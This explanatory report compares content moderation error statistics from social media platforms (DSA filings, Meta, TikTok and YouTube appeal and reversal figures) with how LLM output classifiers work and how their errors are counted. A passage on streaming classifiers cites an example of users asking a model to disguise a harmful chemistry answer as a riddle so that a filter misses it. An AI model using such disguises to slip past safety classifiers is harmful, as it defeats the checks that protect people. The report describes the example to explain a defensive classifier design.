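# What Content Moderation Error Records Predict for LLM Output Filtering

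## How platform moderation and LLM output filters work, and how their errors are counted

Content moderation is how an online platform enforces its rules on what users post. The platform deletes some posts, shows others to fewer people and suspends some accounts. On the largest social media services, software now makes most of these decisions. Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use similar software to screen what people ask a model and what it writes back. The core component in both cases is a classifier, an automated system that scores how likely a piece of content is to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the service acts.

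Classifiers mistakenly block some harmless content and let some harmful content through. Platforms have published figures on these errors for years, while LLM companies have published much less. Platforms' error records might help predict the errors of LLM filters if the two kinds of filter work similarly and their operators count errors similarly.

A good part of the platform record comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Oversight Board. The DSA, the European Union's law on online services, requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal, hear their complaints and report on their moderation. The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits. Eight large social media platforms filed about 630 million of these statements of reasons in a public database during the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting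 by Social Media Platforms*). The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up in 2020 to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

### A post on a platform

One way to check a picture uploaded to Facebook that takes little computation is to compute its hash, a short digital fingerprint, and look it up in a list of fingerprints from material already banned. This works very well on copies but less well on near-copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three pictures: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a nearly identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. Matching too loosely will delete the true version, while matching too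 strictly will miss the screenshot.

If nothing matches, classifiers score the post. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. The enforcement system applies the threshold. A platform can set a high threshold for automatic removal and a lower one for review, so that reviewers see only the doubtful cases.

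According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals happen without human review, and many happen before any other user has seen the post. Meta's reviewers see the potentially most harmful posts first. Meta then trains the classifier on their decisions, which improves it but can also make it repeat misreadings of the rules that are common among reviewers.

When a platform removes a post, it notifies the user, who can appeal. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain. The platform then reviews its decision and restores the post if the appeal succeeds. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes giving more first decisions to newer AI systems once they have consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests, while people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Some of the published error record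 therefore comes from systems that Meta is replacing.

### A question to a chatbot

A chatbot exchange goes through more checks than a post does, and in far less time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, attached files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also uses hash matching to compare uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists hash matching, blocklists and classifiers among the company's methods.

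If the request passes, the model may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, treats that training as a different kind of safeguard from classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs. Companies usually use both. A refusal by the model is different from a block, which comes from an output filter, meaning a classifier outside the model that stops, replaces or reroutes the model's output. The term "output filter" also covers the check on the request.

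Logs do not always show whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it. Claude Fable 5's API returns the same stop signal in both cases, and only an accompanying category shows that a classifier was responsible. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that the details containing this category can be missing. A count of wrongful blocks from such logs may therefore include some of the model's over-refusals, in which it declined requests that broke no rule.

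Another check runs while the model is writing. LLMs produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design in which a classifier first reads the prompt alone, then evaluates the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. The classifier needs the prompt because users can ask the model to disguise its answer. In one of the paper's examples, the answer explains how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". It looks like a harmless riddle, and a reader needs the clues in the prompt to see that it describes making hydrochloric acid.

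Checking every exchange this closely takes a lot of computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It passes roughly a tenth of traffic to a larger, more accurate one, and only the larger one can block. Platforms similarly refer doubtful posts to human reviewers, but here a second classifier does the review. Because the first classifier can flag an exchange but not block it, it can raise many false alarms that users never notice.

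Most blocked requests to Fable models go to an older Opus model instead, a step called fallback, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, however, get no answer. If a classifier flags an answer partway through, developers who have switched fallback on keep the text already written, and the weaker Opus model continues from there. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may withhold an answer from a user it suspects while it runs further checks, and the user sees none of the answer if it fails them.

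OpenAI sends an error and a warning email to an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, and cuts off its access to the model if such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. It can also bar a single end user of the organisation's application, but currently has no way to reverse that for the individual. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes bans for problematic content on ChatGPT as rare, and OpenAI accepts appeals from people who believe it deactivated their account in error.

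Users have no comparable way to appeal a single blocked answer. Anthropic suggests that they edit the message and try again, or send feedback, which the company uses to narrow its classifiers, but it does not promise a ruling on the request itself. European law does not fill the gap, because only some features of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only those. Appeals against individual removals are one of the main sources of evidence about platforms' errors, and this evidence is largely missing for individual answers blocked by LLM filters.

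### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

In any pipeline, a filter either blocks an item or lets it through, and the item either breaks the rules or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a hypothetical service that handles a million items, 1,000 of which break its rules.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 400 (correct block) | 600 (false negative, or missed harm) | 1,000 |
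| Permitted | 100 (false positive, or wrongful block) | 998,900 (correct pass) | 999,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates follow from the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (400 + 998,900) / 1,000,000, or 99.93%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that truly broke the rules: 400 / 500, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter caught: 400 / 1,000, or 40%.
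- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the filter wrongly blocked: 100 / 999,000, or about 0.01%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that truly break the rules: 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

This filter is 99.93% accurate but misses six harmful items in ten. Permitted items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so accuracy mostly measures how well the filter leaves permitted content alone. If the operator switched the filter off, recall would fall to zero, but accuracy would fall only to 99.9%. Real reports show the same gap between accuracy and recall. For example, Facebook's own figures, as collected by Trujillo and colleagues, give an accuracy that rounds to 100% and a recall of 52%.

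Precision depends on the other rates in a way that matters for any forecast:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all traffic that the filter blocks correctly, and the denominator is the share it blocks in total, correctly or wrongly. In the table, the filter blocks 0.04% of traffic correctly and 0.01% wrongly, so the fraction is 0.04/0.05, or 80%.

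If the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, is used on a service where one item in 10,000 breaks the rules instead of one in 1,000, its precision drops to 29%, because out of a million items it rightly blocks 40 and still wrongly blocks about 100. On a service where one item in 100 breaks the rules, its precision would be 98%. A platform's precision figure can therefore be applied to an LLM filter, even one built in exactly the same way, only if the two services have similar base rates. Recall and the false positive rate transfer better because neither is calculated from the base rate, but they can also shift if the content gets harder to judge. For example, a biology classifier will probably make more wrongful blocks per thousand harmless questions from virologists than per thousand from schoolchildren.

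Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also stops more permitted ones, and raising it does the reverse. A classifier that is working as intended can therefore have a high false positive rate because its operator chose a low threshold.

These calculations assume that someone knows which items broke the rules. To estimate precision, people have to judge a sample of removed items again. Meta's *Precision* describes how this works on Facebook and Instagram. Staff relabel sampled posts under Meta's own policy, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, and Meta reports the result as a range to allow for sampling error. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), states that "wrong" in its formulas means inconsistent with the platform's fixed policy standard, not wrong in some outside or moral sense, so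 a platform can have high precision even if its rules are bad.

Recall is much harder to establish, because somebody has to find the violations among the items left up. At the rates in the table above, a reviewer who checked 1,000 random items from those let through would expect to find fewer than one missed harm. The DSA's reporting template includes accuracy, precision and recall, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what accuracy should be computed from. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that no complaint overturned, and then improve the figure by granting fewer complaints.

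An LLM company's false positive rate also depends on how it defines an error. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its assigned scope. That scope includes "dual-use" biology, work that could serve medicine or weapons, so blocking a vaccine researcher's honest question about a pathogen may count as correct. Anthropic also blocks very likely harmless requests in a safety margin around that scope, and at the launch of Fable 5 it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. A false positive rate measured against the classifier's scope will look lower than one measured against the user's intent, so comparing it with a platform's rate means little without knowing which measure was used.

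### Where the settings differ

Four differences between the settings could make a forecast wrong even if everyone counted errors the same way. The most obvious is that posts are usually public, while a chatbot's answers are private. Other users can report a harmful post that the platform missed, and researchers can search for others. Usually only the person who asked for a harmful answer sees it, and that person has little reason to complain. Missed harms should therefore be harder to find in LLM records, and a low count is weaker evidence that few occurred.

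A post is also a fixed item, whereas an LLM user can have an answer generated again. Someone whose harmless question is blocked can reword it, so a wrongful block does less harm on average than a wrongful deletion, but attackers can reword their requests too. Retries also distort the error count. Bricken and colleagues note that resending the same request to the same model triggers the block again, so one user may leave several wrongful blocks in the log.

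The damage from a missed post tends to grow with the number of people who see it, whereas an LLM's answer reaches one user and the damage depends on what that user does next. Usually that is nothing much, but the worst case might be catastrophic. Anthropic gave that worst case as its reason for accepting so many wrongful blocks in biology, and any estimate of the harm from missed content and wrongful blocks has to allow for it.

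Finally, a platform can take hours over a doubtful post and have a person review it, but an LLM filter has to decide while the user waits. Even when OpenAI delays an answer, it uses the time only for more automated checks. Human review comes later, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff assessing the accounts and conversations that software has flagged.

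## What platforms measure about their own mistakes

Since December 2025, Meta has published an estimate of the precision of its removals on Facebook and Instagram, based on a sample that people relabel in several languages. Meta says it reports the estimate as a 95% confidence range, but its headline figures so far have been single numbers.

A simple random sample of about 2,300 relabelled posts would be enough to give a range as narrow as 98% to 99%, however many millions Meta removed. But that range accounts only for sampling error, not for labellers' mistakes. If 95% of removed posts broke the rules and labellers misjudged 5% of both violating and permitted posts, they would find only about 90.5% violating, because they would wrongly clear more posts than they wrongly condemned. Using two labellers and a tiebreaker, as Meta sometimes does, would cut the labelling error in this example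 to under 1% if the three people made their mistakes independently, but people who learned the rules from the same training probably don't.

The first figures covered the third quarter of 2025, when precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Facebook's figure barely changed, while Instagram's seems to have improved more. However, Instagram's average would also rise if it removed fewer posts of a kind that is hard to judge, even if it judged individual posts no better.

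Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of everything people post. In the third quarter of 2025 it removed under 1% of hundreds of billions of items, and under 0.1% in error, so about one removal in ten was wrong. The 0.1% figure is close to a false positive rate, because nearly all posts are permitted, and it is more useful than the one-in-ten figure for predicting how often a filter will interfere with ordinary users. It also makes a large number of mistakes look small. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, a news report by Nightingale, attributes to Meta a count of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. If those counts are right, the two services together made over 50 million wrongful removals in three months, which is less than 0.03% of all posts even if the total was only 200 billion.

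Meta also checks for errors before launch. Its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), filed under the DSA, describes running each new automated tool silently at first. The tool logs what it would have done, and human reviewers judge those decisions on current posts. After launch, Meta monitors the volume of removals and appeals and the rate at which appeals succeed, and investigates if any of them looks abnormal. An LLM company could run the same silent test on an output filter.

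### The figures filed under the DSA

The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, introduced a common template to make the reports comparable (*Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*). The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of numbers below show the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues compiled from eight platforms. The last column is calculated from those three.

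| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | about 75% |
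| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

If all three measures describe the same set of items, they fix the share of those items that broke the rules:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

The numerator is the number of errors per item. The denominator is the number of errors per violating item, which is the sum of the misses (1 − recall) and the wrongful removals (recall/precision − recall). Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the share of items that violate the rules, which is the base rate.

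The results show that the platforms measured different things. A base rate of 1% is believable for everything people post, but 96% is too high, so TikTok must have calculated its accuracy on items that nearly all broke the rules. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of items, because a filter with 94% precision and 95% recall has an accuracy of at least 89% on any mix of content, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged over countries or used different samples for different measures.

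TikTok's filing gives a recall of 93.8%. According to the trade news site Social Media Today, TikTok described the same figure as the share of all violating content that its automated systems acted on without human review. TikTok can only count violating content that somebody has found, so the figure probably measures how much of the known violating content software handles, and leaves out whatever both the software and the staff missed. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). That percentage measures automation and gives little indication of how much harmful video stays up.

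Facebook's recall of 52% is lower than TikTok's, but it may be the more credible figure. It means that Facebook's automation removes 52 of every 100 posts that break the rules and misses 48. At 96% precision, it also wrongly removes about two permitted posts for every 52 it removes correctly, so missed violations outnumber wrongful removals by about 22 to one. Accuracy still rounds to 100% because violating posts are so rare. The figures also imply that the automation wrongly removes at most about two permitted posts in 10,000.

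Reviewers will have removed some of the 48 missed posts. In the first half of 2025, about 19% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU were not automated. If the proportion was similar six months later, reviewers would have removed roughly 12 of the 48.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content is much stranger. At that rate, its automation would catch three of every 2,000 violating items, and switching the filter off would not change its accuracy at two decimal places. Yet YouTube also reported about 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative against user content in the EU during the same six months. If automation took most of those actions, there would have been more than ten billion violating items, or over 20 for each of YouTube's 479 million EU users, which is hard to believe. The recall figure probably covers a narrower set of automated decisions. YouTube also filed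 ranges where the template asked for averages, which makes any single number doubtful.

Most of this table is therefore a poor basis for predicting an LLM filter's errors. Only the two Meta rows, and perhaps LinkedIn's, look like measurements of a filter working on ordinary traffic.

### Why Facebook has two precision figures

Even Meta's figures differ between sources. Facebook's precision is 96% in the DSA filing and about 91% in Meta's own report, so the share of removals that were wrongful is 4% in one and about 9% in the other. The gap is wider for Instagram, at 97% in the filing compared with "more than 87%" for the third quarter of 2025.

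The difference in dates cannot explain this. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one removal in ten was wrong, and that quarter falls within the half-year the DSA filing covers.

Another possibility is that the DSA figure covers only automated decisions, while Meta's global metric also covers decisions by people, who get the harder cases. In the EU in the first half of 2025, software made over 99% of Facebook's spam removals but only 11% of its removals for violence and incitement. If the 81% of removals that were automated had a precision of 96%, the rest would need a precision of about 69% to bring the overall figure down to 91%. Reviewers may do that badly on the most ambiguous posts, but 69% would be surprisingly low, and the difference in coverage seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

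The DSA figure also covers only the EU, while Meta's metric is global. Meta says its metric covers most, but not all, enforcement actions under its Community Standards, its main rules for users.

Meta's previous DSA report suggests another explanation. For the first half of 2025, Meta gave a different indicator of accuracy, the "automation overturn rate", or the share of automated actions it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, so 95.9% of automated actions stood, which is very close to the 96% precision Facebook filed six months later. This may be a coincidence, but if Meta carried the old method into the new template, its "precision" would be the share of decisions that were not overturned, and every mistake without a successful appeal or other correction would count as a correct decision. Meta warned that not all errors lead to a restored post and that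 not every restored post was an error.

The overturn rate also depends heavily on what a platform counts. Meta broke the rate down by language for ordinary Facebook posts, and in all 24 official EU languages it was higher than the combined 4.1%, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure must include a lot besides those posts. It probably includes account closures, since Meta automatically closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months and automatically removed only 19 million ordinary posts. Closing a fake account is an easy decision that few people contest, so including tens of millions of these closures would lower the combined rate and make the system look more precise.

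For these reasons, Meta's global figure of about 91% is a better guide than the 96% to the risk that a removed post was permitted. The 91% is based on people reviewing the posts again, whereas nobody outside Meta can tell what the 96% is based on.

### Missing languages and conflicting counts

The DSA requires the largest platforms to break their accuracy figures down by official EU language, because an average can hide large differences between languages. In Meta's report for the first half of 2025, the overturn rate was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. These differences are hard to interpret, because the higher Italian rate may mean that the classifier makes more mistakes in Italian, or that Italian users complain more and Meta corrects more of its mistakes.

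In the first harmonised reports, Trujillo and colleagues found complete language breakdowns only for Facebook and Instagram. X covered seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all. The paper says in one passage that LinkedIn covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat said it generally does not or cannot track the language of content. This seems a fair excuse for pictures, but a chatbot company would have less of an excuse because its filters mostly process text.

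The volume of moderation is uncertain too. Under the DSA, platforms report their actions twice, as individual statements of reasons in a public database and as totals in their transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions. The counts roughly matched for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. TikTok had 169 million actions in the database and 259 million in its report, while Snapchat had 0.7 million in the database and 20 million in its report. For user content on YouTube, the database held 170,000 actions and the report 30 million. X reported 21 million such actions and entered none of them in the database.

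The two channels are also inconsistent about how much moderation was automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements of reasons in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared. They gave X the lowest score of the eight platforms for its database entries and a joint top score for its reports, and suspect that separate teams produce the two.

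These conflicts matter for error rates because every rate needs a denominator. A Danish report, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (roughly, "A rosy picture of transparency"), calculated that YouTube takes about 10,000 moderation actions per million EU users each month, and Pinterest about 355,000. With the database's number for YouTube, the result would have been about 60. A gap between two platforms may reflect their rules, their users or only how they record their actions.

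*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's filings, distinguishes between consistency within a report, consistency between reporting channels, and consistency over time. The new template has made consistency over time harder to achieve for now, because the later figures have no direct equivalent of Meta's overturn rate for early 2025. The European Commission met the platforms on 2 December 2026 to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the two channels, and the participants promised to cooperate, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

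### What happened when platforms changed their enforcement

It is hard to judge the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed harms from figures for a single period, so it helps to look at times when a platform became stricter or more lenient.

YouTube let its classifiers remove more videos without human review in the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 kept many reviewers at home. It knowingly accepted more wrongful removals in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety. By YouTube's figures, removals rose from about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements on appeal from about 41,000 to 160,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half. By September, YouTube was handing work back to human reviewers.

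Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so a change in how readily people complained probably doesn't explain the jump in successful appeals. The jump is good evidence that removals had become less precise, but we can't calculate their precision from it, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose videos were removed. Nobody knows how much additional harm the extra five million removals prevented, because YouTube published no estimate of what its usual mix of software and reviewers would have missed that quarter.

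In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and it focused its enforcement on severe violations and illegal activity. By the summer, it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

This is a count of mistakes, and a platform can reduce it just by removing less. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and then cuts its removals to 250 at the same precision, its mistakes fall by 75% to 25. Its judgement is no better, and it now leaves up 675 harmful posts that it would previously have removed. Something like this may have happened at Meta. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The two percentages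 cover different regions, so they can't show whether Meta's mistakes fell for this reason. A precision figure from before January 2025 could have shown this, but the first one Meta published was for the third quarter of that year.

In the second quarter of 2025, Meta reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (its share of content views) had risen, and attributed the rise to changes it had made to reduce mistakes. This is the clearest evidence in Meta's reports that wrongful removals and missed harms trade off against each other. Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of violation. That could mean that many of the abandoned removals had prevented little harm. It could also mean that prevalence is too coarse a measure to show the damage, particularly to small groups of users who see a lot of abuse that few others see.

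Later figures suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. In the fourth quarter, violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to adjustments in its detection technology. Apart from one brief episode, the rate of mistakes held steady. A better classifier can reduce misses without adding wrongful removals, which is not possible by lowering the threshold on the same classifier. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was back at 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and on Instagram it had risen from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributes both increases to world events. Prevalence depends on what people post as well as on how well the filter works, so a single rise or fall is weak evidence about the filter.

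A bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta gave no error rate for the quarter, but such a short spike can have little effect on a quarterly average. For example, if one removal in ten is normally wrong and wrongful removals double for three days, precision drops from 90% to about 82% on those days but by only about 0.3 percentage points for the quarter.

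We can learn almost nothing about the trade-off from the bug, because it made the filter worse rather than stricter. Meta did not report catching more harmful content as a result. An LLM filter could also perform very badly for a week without this showing in a company's quarterly or half-yearly figures, though it would show in daily counts.

### The company as its own judge

All of these figures are measured against the company's own rules. When a platform changes a rule, its error rates can change even if its software and users behave exactly as before. In early 2025, YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, and its violative view rate, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, rose slightly as a result, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that people watched more gambling videos. Relaxing a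 rule has the opposite effect, so comparing Meta's figures from before and after its January 2025 policy changes is risky. An LLM company's error rates can likewise change when it widens or narrows the list of topics its filter should block.

The company also produces the labels, and they are less stable than the decimal places suggest. In the second quarter of 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise, but Meta said that only its measurement had changed. In the fourth quarter, prevalence rose by around half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta again attributed the increase to how samples were labelled, after it had changed reviewers' training and the way their work was organised. If the labels behind the precision figure are equally sensitive, a change of a few points, such as Instagram's rise from above 87% to about 92%, could come from changes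 in labelling rather than enforcement.

In March 2026, Meta said that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report shows the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to LLMs it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. The LLMs may well have caused the drop, but if similar models both remove the content and label the samples, they may miss the same violations, which would then go uncounted. An outside auditor with access to the posts could check this by labelling the same samples independently.

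Missed harms are the hardest mistakes to measure, even for a company that wants to. Estimating prevalence as finely as 0.20–0.21% with 95% confidence would require labelling about three million randomly sampled views. A company can avoid most of that labelling by sampling more heavily where a classifier already suspects a violation. But then its estimate for all other content rests on relatively few labels, and any harm the classifier cannot recognise would be in that content. Prevalence also gives most weight to posts that many people saw, which suits a nude picture in a public feed better than a threat sent to one person. Weighting by views would add nothing for a chatbot, because nearly every answer has a single reader. An LLM company would have to sample the answers themselves, and to catch the rare dangerous ones it would need either a very large sample or a good idea of which answers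 to check.

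## What appeals and reversals show

Few platforms relabel a sample of their removals, as Meta does, but all the large ones report appeals in the EU. Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves in the first two years of the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

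The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals in which the platform overturned its original decision. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled these rates from the harmonised reports that platforms filed for the second half of 2025:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
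| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Across all services that disclosed outcomes, the rate was 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

These reversal rates don't reliably measure error. TikTok's rate is nearly five times YouTube's, but YouTube's own rate was very different six months earlier. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) shows that YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764 in the first half of 2025, a reversal rate of 56%. Most of those reversals lifted limits on what creators could earn from a video, so the 56% has little to do with removals.

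YouTube's reversal rate fell from 56% to under 10% in six months, too much for better moderation alone to explain. Over the same period, complaints rose from about 490,000 to 7.0 million. The later total may include complaints from advertisers, which Google listed separately in the earlier report. Adding them to the earlier figures gives 2.2 million complaints and a reversal rate of about 40%. Even with that adjustment, complaints more than tripled and the rate fell by three quarters, so either different people were complaining or YouTube was counting different things.

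### Who appeals and who decides

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wronged users appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 20 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 20 of the 38, or 53%. If the platform then made appealing so easy that everyone did it, the same reviewer would reverse only 10%, even though the classifier had made the same mistakes.

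In general,

reversal rate = (e × a × g + (1 − e) × b × h) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the share of removals that were wrong, a and b are the shares of wronged and other users who appeal, and g and h are the shares of justified and unjustified appeals that the reviewer grants. Platforms publish the result but none of the five quantities behind it. A reviewer who granted only half of the justified appeals in the example would bring the rate down from 53% to 26%, and the platform would look more accurate because its reviewer was worse.

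Google published both a reversal rate and a measurement from a random sample for Maps, which companies rarely do. People checked a sample of contributions, such as reviews and photos, from the first half of 2025 and found that the automated system had decided 88% of them correctly. Over the same six months, Google reversed its decision in 61% of the Maps complaints it ruled on. The 88% includes contributions that the system rightly left alone, so more than 12% of its removals could have been wrong. Even so, the reversal rate alone would have made the system look far worse than the sample did.

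The gap can be much wider when few people appeal. On Google Shopping, merchants appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions in that half-year, and Google overturned 71% of the appeals it closed, which came to less than 0.05% of all actions. These figures are consistent with an error rate below 0.05% if merchants appealed every mistake, or around 71% if the unappealed actions were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Not every reversal means the classifier misread what it was given, because Google sometimes reverses a decision after the appellant supplies new information.

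Appeals are more common on social media but still rare. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints are about 6% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative in the EU in the same half-year. Some users don't care enough to appeal, and others don't know what they would be arguing against. GFF, a German civil liberties group, argues in a legal complaint that platforms often leave people unsure why they lost a post or an account. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

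The company that made the decision also reviews the appeal. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), the company's own content moderators decide appeals, using the same guidelines as in the original review. They can't spend long on each one. Staffing figures in Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) imply that TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in late 2025. If they handled all the complaints, each would have had to decide more than 30 per working day on top of any other reviewing. A hurried reviewer could uphold the original decision without checking it properly, or restore anything doubtful.

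### A floor under the error rate

Dividing reversals by all removals, instead of by appeals, gives a more useful number. TikTok removed 175,302,085 videos worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8,360,780, IT-Online reported:

8,360,780 / 175,302,085 = 4.8%

If every reinstated video was within the rules, TikTok was wrong in at least 4.8% of its removals. The true share is higher because some users never appeal wrongful removals and others lose their appeals. The share would be 9.5% if TikTok reinstated half of the videos it wrongly removed, and 19% if it reinstated a quarter.

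This is only a rough floor. TikTok will have reinstated some of those videos a quarter after it removed them. In the third quarter it removed more videos, 204.5 million, and reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The reinstatement rate is 4.4% for the third quarter and 4.6% for the two quarters together, so timing makes little difference. Moderators may also have reinstated some videos that did break the rules, which is a bigger concern because the true floor would then be lower.

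The same figures give a lower bound on the false positive rate. TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploads, so the reinstated videos were about 0.024% of uploads, or roughly one in 4,200.

Companies tend to present this floor as if it were the error rate. In reply to criticism of its moderation, TikTok (2026) said that it had restored fewer than 5% of removed videos, and presented that figure as data about its accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined the error rate of its automated moderation as the proportion of videos and ads that the company reinstated after an appeal, and put that rate at about 6%.

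The 97.6% precision in TikTok's EU filing implies that 2.4% of decisions were wrong, half the global floor of 4.8%. An error rate cannot be lower than its own floor, so the two figures must cover different things. The global figure counts only videos, including those that people removed. The EU figure counts only automated decisions, and TikTok's EU removals include comments, livestreams, advertisements and product listings as well as videos, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok reserves automated removal for the clearest violations, so automated decisions should have a lower error rate.

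But the difference between software and people probably isn't the whole explanation. According to figures in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, software took down 152.6 million of the 175.3 million videos. If 2.4% of those removals were wrong, software accounted for about 3.7 million of the reinstated videos and people for the other 4.7 million. People would then have been wrong in at least 21% of their removals.

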